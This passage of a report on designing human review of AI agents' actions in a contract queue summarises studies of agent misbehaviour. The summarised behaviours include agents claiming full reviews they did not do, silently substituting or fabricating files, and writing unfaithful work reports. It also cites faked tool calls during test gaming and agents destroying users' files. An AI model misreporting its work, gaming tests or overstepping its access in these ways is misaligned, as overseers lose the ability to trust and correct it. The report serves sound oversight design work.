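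### How a short command hides a large effect

The call selects records by supplier, not by contract. The warehouse supplier has one contract in the register, so the call changed one record. If the supplier had six contracts, the same call would have marked all six as checked, although the agent had looked at only one. The call doesn't show how many records it affects, because that depends on what is in the register.

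The text of a command may not show a reviewer what it will do to a computer's files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory, because the computer reads "~" as shorthand for that directory. In another, the user saw a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file contains.

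Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported failures. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. Zhong and colleagues think people who face many prompts they can't interpret end up allowing everything. That is plausible, though the reports can't prove it. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often approval prompts fail or how many mistakes they prevent.

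Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. A statement of effects should therefore explain how to undo an action and how long that is possible.

### The warehouse actions as statements of effects

Suppose that purchasing staff may place orders with a supplier once the register shows "terms checked". The two actions could then appear like this:

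| | Register entry | Email to the supplier | Where the page gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Warehouse contract: "awaiting review" | No reply sent on the supplier's terms | The register and the mail system |
| After | Warehouse contract: "terms checked" | "Please send your insurance certificate. We have no objection to the other terms." | The register and the mail system |
| Who is affected | Purchasing staff, who may now place orders | The supplier's contract manager | A list the department keeps; the address on the email |
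| How many, how much | 1 record, for a contract worth £180,000 a year | 1 message, 1 outside recipient | A count by the software; the contract record |
| Undo | Yes, but orders placed in the meantime would stand | No. The company can send a correction | Rules the department wrote for each type of action |
| Authority | The agent's standing instruction | The agent's general permission to email suppliers. No person approved this message | The agent's permission settings |

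The first two rows form a before-and-after comparison, which lawyers already know from marked-up drafts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same format for batches, where the agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all the changes together. For the register, this could be a daily list of changed contracts, each with its old and new status. If one supplier's call had changed six records, the list would include the five contracts that nobody had reviewed.

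The department gave the agent permission to write to suppliers so that it could ask for documents, but the last row shows the lawyer that the agent used that permission to comment on contract terms. Neither the email nor the log makes this obvious.

A statement of effects is more useful before the action than after it, but the software then has to determine the effects in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back every change an agent makes until the user agrees to it. It lists the files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted. A legal department could get a similar result by having the agent save emails as drafts and mark entries in its register as "pending".

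To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted files. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked normally, it let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. When it received a list of the actual changes after each command, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of these, a script copied the source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals, which the agent took to be an ordinary part of publishing software.

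In those three tasks the changes were still on hold, so a user could have rejected them, but the test involved no users. A list of effects seems to help most when one of them is plainly out of place. The sentence "We have no objection to the other terms" looks normal in an email to a supplier, so the lawyer has to know the contract to see that it is a mistake.

YoloFS also interrupted the user less. On 112 routine tasks, it required an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, because it prompted the user only about files outside the project.

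### Showing how much the agent read

The agent's other four calls changed nothing, but the proposal depends on what they returned. The page for the warehouse contract already shows that the agent opened three of four documents. This is weak evidence that it read them thoroughly, since an agent can open a document and read very little of it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used logs to measure how much agents read when asked to review sets of files, including a software team's planning documents and a collection of mathematical proofs. The study tested 12 recent models and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Even when they had read at least part of every file, they read less than half of the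 lines in 17.8% of runs.

Most of the incomplete reviews were misleading. In 52.8% of them the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. A contract with three annexes is a much smaller task. But the warehouse agent made the same mistake with four documents, and nothing in its proposal showed the mistake.

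Agents can also hide their failure to open a document. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks designed to be impossible to complete as asked. In one type of task, the agent couldn't open the file the user had named, but a similar file was in the same folder. On average, 54% of the time, the models used the similar file without telling the user. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, though Smyth and colleagues' results give little reason to assume so.

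Telling three of the models not to guess and to report any problem reduced their rates of concealment from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. Concealment by the same three models also fell, by 22 to 40 percentage points, when the researchers stopped requiring a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list. The contract agent has to choose "accept", "amend" or "escalate", so the department should probably add "could not establish" to the list.

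The page should show these problems from the log next to the evidence they affect. The entries below are invented, and most describe things that could have happened in the warehouse case but did not.

| What happened | What the page shows |
|---|---|
| The agent read the whole document | Main agreement, version of 2 September, pages 1–30 of 30. Passage cited: clause 14 |
| It read part of a document | Annex 2, installation timetable: page 1 of 3 |
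| A search found nothing | "Insurance certificate": no match in the contract folder. Shared mailbox not searched |
| A search returned only some of the matches | Earlier contracts with this supplier: 20 of 64 returned, newest first |
| The agent used a different source | Requested: liability policy 2026, would not open. Used: liability policy 2025 |

The software can record which pages the model received but not which ones it relied on, so the agent has to supply the citation. The software can at least check whether the quoted words appear in the document.

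### The agent's account and the system's log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's work. The agent writes a plan beforehand and a report afterwards, and the surrounding software logs the tool calls it carried out. The plan and the report are both model-generated text, so either can describe actions that never took place.

Such errors are common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. Others misreported what a tool had returned or cited a check that had tested something else. Correcting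 these problems took users an average of 4.3 more messages.

A lawyer doesn't have time for that many exchanges in a 12-minute review, and she is less likely than a developer to know when to challenge the agent. The page should therefore use the log to show what the agent did, and use the agent's report only for its stated reasons. Software can also compare the log with the report, as a later section explains.

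Even a log can mislead. In some of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the file the agent had to download did not exist. In an average of 45% of those runs, the agent wrote a file itself and presented it as the real one, and sometimes it then analysed the made-up file. If the contract agent did this with Annex 3, the log would correctly record that it had opened a document called "Annex 3, service levels". The lawyer would also need to see that the agent had created the document a minute earlier, so the page should show where each file came from as well as its name.

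Logs can also have gaps. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the software that runs coding agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader, mostly because tool calls were missing. One program produced 31 of the 33, so the department should ask its own supplier about gaps in its logs rather than assume the same rate applies.

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The investigators, from the research organisation METR, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A contract agent has far less reason to falsify its log, but keeping the log where the agent can't change it is an easy precaution.

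The best evidence of a tool call's effect comes from the system where the effect occurred. The mail system has a copy of the sent message, and the register should keep a history of its changes. In one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Its log might have shown that a command ran without an error, and only the folder would have shown that the file was gone.

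### When the tool's answer is incomplete

A complete log can still contain misleading tool output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, the tool reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. Another tool reported searching the full text of a document when it had stopped after the first million characters.

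Jeffries gave three current models the same search results in two wordings. With the original kind of wording, 62% to 100% of answers made unsupported claims about what the search had covered, how many documents existed, or how certain an estimate was. When the wording stated the limits, 0% to 20% did. In some cases the clearer wording also told the models how to treat the limits, so disclosure alone may not explain the whole drop. The study covered only one archive's tools.

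Jeffries didn't test how people interpret the tool's output, but a lawyer who read "Found 20 document(s)" would have no more reason to be suspicious than the models did. If the contract agent searched for earlier disputes with the warehouse supplier, she would need to know whether the search had returned all of them. Whoever builds the page should find out each tool's limits and display them with its results.

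Clearer wording didn't stop the models from confusing the archive's separate numbering systems for documents and scanned pages. They still presented a document number as a scan number in 94% of answers, even when the text labelled it correctly. A supplier number and a contract number are just as easy to confuse. A lawyer is unlikely to notice a wrong number but would notice the wrong supplier's name, so the page should show a name beside every number.

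### Websites that mislead the agent and the reviewer

The agent also encounters material designed to bring about a particular result. For example, a supplier's website might have a pre-ticked box that accepts its latest general terms when someone downloads a contract. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) studies how agents and people respond to designs like this.

The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature. They recruited 22 adults through social media and personal contacts. Each did eight tasks alone and, for the other eight, watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. Participants could pause the recording, or skip the rest to show that they disagreed with the agent. These are some of the results:

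| Manipulative feature | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Details held back until late in the process | 70% | 100% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

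According to the paper's text, oversight helped with 14 of the 16 features, but the paper's figures show an improvement for 10, no change for four and a decline for two. Each percentage is based on roughly a dozen people or fewer, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The two largest gains, in the first two rows, are probably real, but the participants were only partly responsible for them. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation on both of those websites. Participants also tended to end a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. Stopping is often the right choice, but a lawyer who stopped every contract that looked slightly odd would soon fall behind.

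Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, and one admitted, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

Tang and colleagues recommend showing what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it noticed. That would help, but it could still leave out the ticked box on the supplier's website. Two agents in the study noticed such a box and left it alone, one reasoning that it was already ticked and needed no action. The log shows no click when an agent leaves a box alone, so for any online form, the review page should show every setting the agent submitted, including those it didn't change,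 and a screenshot from just before submission.

Lawyers may be better than these participants at spotting an unwelcome term, but they would see only what the page shows them. Text from a supplier, such as "pre-approved by your legal team", should appear as a quotation with the supplier's name, so that lawyers don't mistake it for a finding by the agent or their own department.

### The cost of translation

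Turning tool calls into plain language adds another step that can go wrong. The obvious method is to have a language model describe each call, but the description can omit what the reviewer needs to know. For the email to the warehouse supplier, the model might write "Asked the supplier for the missing insurance certificate", which is true and easy to read but leaves out the only sentence in the email that matters to the reviewer.

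The parts of the statement that the lawyer relies on most should be structured data, which software copies from the log, the register or the mail system without rewording. These include names, amounts, dates, the number of records, the values before and after a change, and the pages read. The department should write the rules about undoing an action and the meaning of codes such as "TC", because neither a log nor a model is a reliable source for them. A model could summarise long material, such as a chain of twenty emails, if the page labels the summary and shows the messages next to it.

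Software can turn these values into sentences with a fixed template for each of the agent's tools, such as "Changed the status of [number] contracts with [supplier] from [old] to [new]". Templates can also mislead. One that always read "Updated the contract record" would be accurate for the warehouse supplier but not for a supplier with six contracts. Someone should test each template on edge cases, such as an action that changes nothing or one that changes hundreds of records, and test it again whenever the tool changes.

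Jeffries found that these faults are easy to overlook. When he had a coding agent inspect an old version of the archive's software, it found 12 misleading outputs that he hadn't known about. Similar checks found faults in two well-known open-source agent systems.

The lawyer should be able to open the original in one click from every line of the statement, whether that is the email as sent, the register entry or the page of the annex. The technical call can appear one level below. She may not understand it, but she can send it to a colleague who does, and it should stay with the record of her decision. If the agent uses a tool that has no template yet, the page should display "No description available for this action" and the call itself. The software should hold the action until someone who understands the call has explained it to her.

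## Designing the reviewer's choices

The lawyer has found the one-month limit in Annex 3. With only a "reject" button, she could stop the company from signing the contract, but she couldn't correct the email to the supplier, reverse the register entry or tell the agent what to do differently. She needs more choices, and software that carries out each one reliably. For a few high-stakes contracts, it also seems worth asking her to record her own view before she sees the agent's.

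### Seven choices besides approve and reject

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend and gives officials two buttons, one to confirm the estimate and one to modify it. Officials reportedly disagree with the estimate only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues suspect that the two-button design encourages agreement. The figures can't prove this, because the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings and officials may have good reason to agree with the rest.

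For the contract queue, these seven choices would cover most situations:

| Choice | When the lawyer would use it | What happens next | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | One sentence in a draft email is wrong | The software keeps her wording and repeats its checks on it | She rejects good work over one sentence, or lets the sentence pass |
| Ask the agent | She can't tell where a figure came from | The agent answers with links to the documents and changes nothing | She guesses, or searches 40 pages |
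| Return to an earlier step | The agent skipped an annex | The agent redoes the later steps, and the old version stays available | The agent starts again and may spoil parts that were right |
| Escalate | The company might accept a lower limit from this supplier | A senior lawyer gets the case with her notes | She decides something beyond her authority |
| Cannot judge | Annex 3 is an unreadable scan | The case goes to someone who can get a better copy | She approves or rejects without grounds, and the record hides this |
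| Undo | The register wrongly shows "terms checked" | The software restores "awaiting review" and lists any effects it can't reverse | Staff keep placing orders after she has rejected the terms |
| Stop all similar actions | The agent may be commenting on terms in other emails | The software blocks every pending and new email of that kind | The agent repeats the mistake while she corrects one case |

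Editing is hard to design because one change can affect later steps. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of a spreadsheet agent with eight people, who could correct one step at a time. Five of them hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict what else would change. In the next version, a correction that affected later steps created a second branch of the work and left the first intact, so users could compare the two. In the contract queue, before the lawyer confirms an edit, the page should list what the agent will redo. It should then mark what changed so that she doesn't have to reread everything.

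Three of the eight participants also wanted to ask the agent follow-up questions. Its answers may not reflect what produced the decision. Even so, a question about evidence, such as "Which documents did you search for a liability limit?", gives the lawyer something to check, which "Are you sure?" probably doesn't.

"Escalate" and "cannot judge" should be separate buttons because they call for different responses. A senior lawyer can decide a case that needs more authority, but can't read a blurred scan any better than the reviewer can. Some reviewers may use "cannot judge" to avoid difficult cases, so the page should ask what is missing. But the department should not penalize reviewers for using the button honestly, or they will go back to guessing.

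Before the lawyer stops all similar actions, the page should show her what the order will affect, for example "This will hold 14 emails to 11 suppliers". Any reviewer should be able to stop the agent, but only a named person should be able to restart it. The recommendations for the stop button and the "cannot judge" option are based on reasoning about the queue, not on experiments with reviewers.

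### How the software pauses and resumes

None of these choices works unless the software can hold an action while a person decides. If the department had required approval for the email to the warehouse supplier, the process would run like this:

1. The agent asks to send the email, and the software intercepts the request before it reaches the mail system.
2. The software saves the agent's state, including its instructions, its results so far, the exact email and the version of each document it read.
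3. It creates a review task. AWS recommends including a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the agent's work.
4. It blocks the email, while the agent continues with steps that don't depend on it.
5. It receives the lawyer's decision and confirms that she has the authority to make it and that nobody else has already decided the case.
6. It checks that the facts have not changed. If the supplier has replaced Annex 3 since she opened the case, her approval lapses and the case returns to her with the change marked.
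7. It sends exactly the email she approved, and the agent resumes from the saved state.

The last two steps are easy to overlook. The lawyer approves one particular email on the basis of particular documents, so if the agent could reword the email afterwards, it could send something she had never seen. If the system crashes just after sending, it must check the mail system before retrying, or the supplier will get the email twice.

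Apache Airflow, an open-source program that runs automated workflows, implements part of this process, as its documentation describes in *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*. The agent produces an output and waits for a reviewer to approve it, reject it or request changes. If the reviewer requests changes, the agent tries again using her comments. By default, she can see at most five versions and must approve or reject the fifth. The system doesn't accept decisions while the agent is revising, so nobody can approve a version that is about to be replaced.

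A legal department would have to add to Airflow's review feature. The review starts only after the agent has produced its output, so it would not stop an email the agent sent along the way, and the documentation does not mention a check for changed facts. Airflow also keeps the agent's working memory in a running process for the whole review. That is reasonable for a review of a few minutes, but if 100 contracts waited overnight, the department would need 100 running processes and could lose an agent's progress whenever one failed.

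### When nobody answers

Every held action needs a rule for what happens if no reviewer responds in time. There are three basic options:

| Rule | What happens to the email | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | It stays in the queue, and the software alerts a second lawyer | The supplier waits, or a deadline passes | Most contract decisions |
| Refuse | The software cancels it and tells the agent it has no approval | Nobody notices that the work stopped | Actions that soon go out of date, such as accepting a one-day offer |
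| Proceed | The software sends it without review | An error reaches the supplier | Reversible actions for which a delay would cost more than a likely mistake |

Contracts should normally be held, provided that someone else is told about the case. A case can wait forever without a time limit, and Airflow has none unless the developer sets one. If that limit passes, the task fails, which amounts to refusal.

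Doing nothing isn't always safe. Suppose a contract renews for another year at midnight unless the company gives notice. If the reviewer holds the notice or refuses to send it, the contract renews. In such cases, the page should show the deadline, and the software should pass the case to a second lawyer well before then. The lawyers should choose the fallback in advance, when they have time to think.

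The records also need to distinguish refusals by a person from automatic refusals after a timeout, as Airflow's do. If both appeared as "rejected", the timeouts would look like judgments made by the department.

### What the decision record should contain

AWS advises organisations to log the reviewer's identity, her reasons and the time of each decision. Airflow stores every version of the agent's output and every comment, but the fields in its documentation don't include the reviewer's name. A record that someone could use a year later to find out why the company accepted a contract would need more than either:

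- the contract, the version of each document, and the version of the agent;
- the exact action the agent proposed;
- what the case page showed, including warnings, missing documents and any sections that were closed by default;
- the lawyer's own view, if she recorded one before she saw the proposal;
- her decision, any edits and her reason;
- who she was, when she opened the case, when she decided, and how many cases she had that day;
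- the result of the check for changed facts, what the software then did, and any later undo.

To preserve what the case page showed, the software should save a copy of the page rather than only the underlying data, because a later redesign would display the same data differently.

The software could also log which documents the reviewing lawyer opened. This might help explain an error, but opening a document doesn't prove that she read it. If managers use the log to rank staff, lawyers will learn to open every document without reading it.

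### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri and colleagues think users should review an agent's work as it happens, not after it is finished. Their system, PISTA, works inside Microsoft Excel and stops whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, the user sees an explanation and the formula involved, and can ask a question, make a correction or go back.

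A study compared PISTA with a plain version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Sixteen people did one financial task with each version, and each task was meant to take no more than 15 minutes.

| Measure | PISTA | Plain agent | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% | The paper calls the two comparable |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | No test reported |
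| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 | Significant (p = 0.015) |

Participants also felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more strongly that the result was their own. Some said that working step by step had shown them problems they would otherwise have missed. The measurements support the conclusion that participants understood the work better, but not that they produced better work. The count of issues includes some that the software found. With 16 people, the study could also easily have missed a modest real difference.

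More trust also had a drawback, as one participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. The participants were 21 to 31 years old, and most used language models often. Twelve were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. The plain agent gave them only a summary to review, so the study can't show whether taking part during the work is better than reviewing it afterwards on a well-designed page.

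For a queue of hundreds, PISTA's approach would take too much time. If the contract agent stopped three times per contract, for the email, the register entry and the proposal, the lawyers would have 900 stops a day and 72 seconds for each. They would also have to wait for the agent between stops or keep switching contracts. PISTA also might not stop for an annex that the agent never opened, because it stops when the agent changes something or makes a consequential decision.

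The approach makes more sense for a single large contract under negotiation, or for the first ten contracts of a new type. A lawyer who works through those ten with the agent can turn her corrections into standing instructions for the hundreds that follow.

### Designs that make people think first

In an ordinary queue, a lawyer reviewing a contract sees the agent's proposal before she has thought about the contract herself. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

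In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI help.

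| Result for the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly more than three times as often with forcing as without it, though people who had no AI help still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

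Over all the questions, however, forcing made no significant difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That drop may be due to chance, but it would matter in the lawyers' queue, where 24 of every 25 proposals are right. The case for forcing still holds because a lawyer who needlessly doubts a good contract loses only a few minutes, whereas approving a bad one could cost the company a large sum.

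The experiment's other well-known finding, that people dislike the designs that help them, has weaker support than its reputation suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences were not statistically significant. However, participants who did better when the suggestions were wrong tended to like and trust their version less.

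Similarly, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that users thought one prompt was more helpful than another, but those who received the supposedly more helpful prompt accepted more faulty work. A department that chose its design by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

### Own view first, a delay or a required reason

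Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's has the best support. Agudo and colleagues asked members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, and showed them an AI assessment either before or after they made their own judgment. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them first. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment didn't test whether recording a view first would have protected them.

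A delay is the easiest design to build, and in the meal experiment it did not do significantly worse than the others. But a lawyer can't form an opinion of a 40-page contract in 30 seconds, as someone can with a picture of a meal, so she would probably use the delay to open another case or check her email.

Requiring reviewers to write reasons has less support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings with 150 people who were planning a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. People followed the chatbot's recommendations 71.7% of the time with no warning, 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss, and 63.0% when the same warning required a written response. The last figure was not significantly different from either of the others. Each group had only 30 people and nothing real was at stake, so the study can't rule out a small benefit from writing, but it gives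 designers a reason not to assume one.

Ghosh and colleagues tested more specific questions. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and the rest did both or neither. The researchers recommend the question about assumptions. Participants accepted less faulty work with it than with the what-if question, but not significantly less than with no question.

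An adjusted analysis in the same paper links the assumptions question to less accurate feedback. That analysis also reverses the paper's finding about which tasks were harder, so it may contain a coding mistake. Until someone resolves this, the study only weakly supports making any question compulsory.

Hiding part of the agent's explanation is another way to make people think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. The lawyers should therefore see the agent's full explanation after recording their own view.

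### What the extra minutes buy

Not all of these designs suit every contract. Suppose the random sample includes a three-page contract for office plants, worth £2,000 a year, on the same day as the warehouse contract, worth £180,000. The times below are rough estimates that a department would have to replace with its own.

| Design | Office plants | Warehouse software |
|---|---|---|
| Own view first | 1 minute; leave out | 3 minutes; use, for one question |
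| 30-second delay | Half a minute; leave out | Half a minute; leave out |
| Written reason | Half a minute; leave out | 1 minute; use, for the record |
| Extra time in practice | None | 4 minutes |

The lawyer can't form a full view of the warehouse contract without reading it, which would take half an hour. The page can instead show her one question relevant to the decision: "What is the lowest limit on the supplier's liability in any of these documents, and where is it?" To answer, she has to search the annexes, where she finds a limit of one month's fees. When she then sees the agent's proposal to accept, she knows something is wrong. The question wouldn't help her catch an error on another subject, such as termination.

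For this to work, the page must hide the agent's view until the reviewer has answered. That means hiding the word "accept", but also the register entry "terms checked" and the sentence "We have no objection to the other terms". She should still see which documents are in the file and which the agent did not open, because she needs those facts for her own search.

Writing a reason takes the reviewer a minute and probably catches few errors, but it is worth doing on a large contract because a sentence such as "Amend: Annex 3 limits liability for lost data to one month's fees" helps the colleague who negotiates with the supplier. The page should prompt for a reason whichever option the reviewer chooses, so that "amend" takes no more effort than "accept".

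If 20 of the day's 90 reviewed contracts get this treatment, the extra 80 minutes take as long as about seven ordinary reviews. If the department makes room by dropping the seven contracts with the lowest risk scores from the 80 it selected, the lawyers will catch about 0.2 fewer errors a day, under the same bell-curve assumption. The 20 high-stakes contracts contain about 2.25 errors if they are typical of the selected ones, so the lawyers would have to raise their detection rate on them from 80% to about 90% to catch as many errors as before. A smaller improvement could still be worthwhile because an error in a £180,000 contract will usually cost more than one in the contract for office plants.

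## Keeping reviewers attentive over a long queue

A lawyer who spots the limit in Annex 3 at nine in the morning could easily miss the same limit at four in the afternoon. On the selective queue she reviews 30 contracts a day, and about three of the proposals are wrong. Habituation may lower her chance of catching them, as she gets used to proposals that look alike and are usually correct. She also gets tired, and even a rested person tends to miss rare errors. Over months of checking contracts through the agent's proposals, she may lose some of her skill at reading them unaided. A break helps with tiredness but probably does little about the other problems, so the department needs more than one remedy.

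In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the main one, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, which leaves her least prepared to step in when it matters most. The lawyer needs her skill for the odd contracts that the contract agent gets wrong, but she used to build that skill by reading the ordinary ones it now handles well.

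### Why people miss rare errors

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged from images whether white blood cells were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of them, although they knew the percentage in advance. They missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common. The lawyers' selective queue also has an error rate of about 10%, with roughly nine wrong proposals in 90 contracts.

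Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is well established for visual searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It cites experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% only because targets became rarer. People remained about as able to tell a target from a harmless item, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

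The effect also appears in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the later session.

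These studies used images, so they don't show how strong the effect is when people read legal text. But a lawyer can raise her threshold for objecting in the same way. After 20 sound contracts, an oddly worded clause that she would have questioned in the morning may look like one more harmless variation. If so, the selective queue has an advantage that the earlier arithmetic left out. It raises the share of wrong proposals from 4% to 10%, which should by itself make lawyers more willing to object.

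Telling reviewers whether they were right can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave people this feedback after every item. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The case page therefore shouldn't follow each approval with a message such as "No problem found".

Reviewers can miss fewer rare problems when they get feedback on a set of cases where those problems are more common. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled blood cells for prize money. People saw the correct answer after labelling a third of the images. They got no feedback on the rest, of which 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, people missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When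 half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. For lawyers, missing fewer problems is usually worth the extra false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the real trials were mixed with extra trials that contained a known target and gave feedback. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. If a department planted only cases with unopened annexes in its queue, its lawyers might get better at noticing those but not out-of-date agreements.

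Other remedies for missed rare targets have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several that didn't reduce the effect, including forcing people to wait before responding and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at. The second failure suggests that reminding a lawyer which pages she hasn't scrolled through may not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

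### What 1,053 testers approved

Reviewers may pay as little attention to agents' permission requests as people pay to those from other software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research that found that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people tend to accept consent notices that look like familiar boilerplate.

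The largest direct test with an agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Until August 2026, the company's coding agent by default asked users to approve many of its commands one by one. Anthropic then announced that an automated check would make most of these decisions, and published the experiment to support the change.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent in an environment set up for the experiment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the experiment was about what they approved.

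Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers let through. The testers stopped six that the check missed, so a tester and the check together would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check performed the same throughout. The decline is consistent with habituation, but each person saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

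The early figure is in some ways more worrying, since 83% of testers approved a dangerous command before they had time to tire. Shorter sessions would not have prevented these approvals, which some testers may have made out of habit from using other software.

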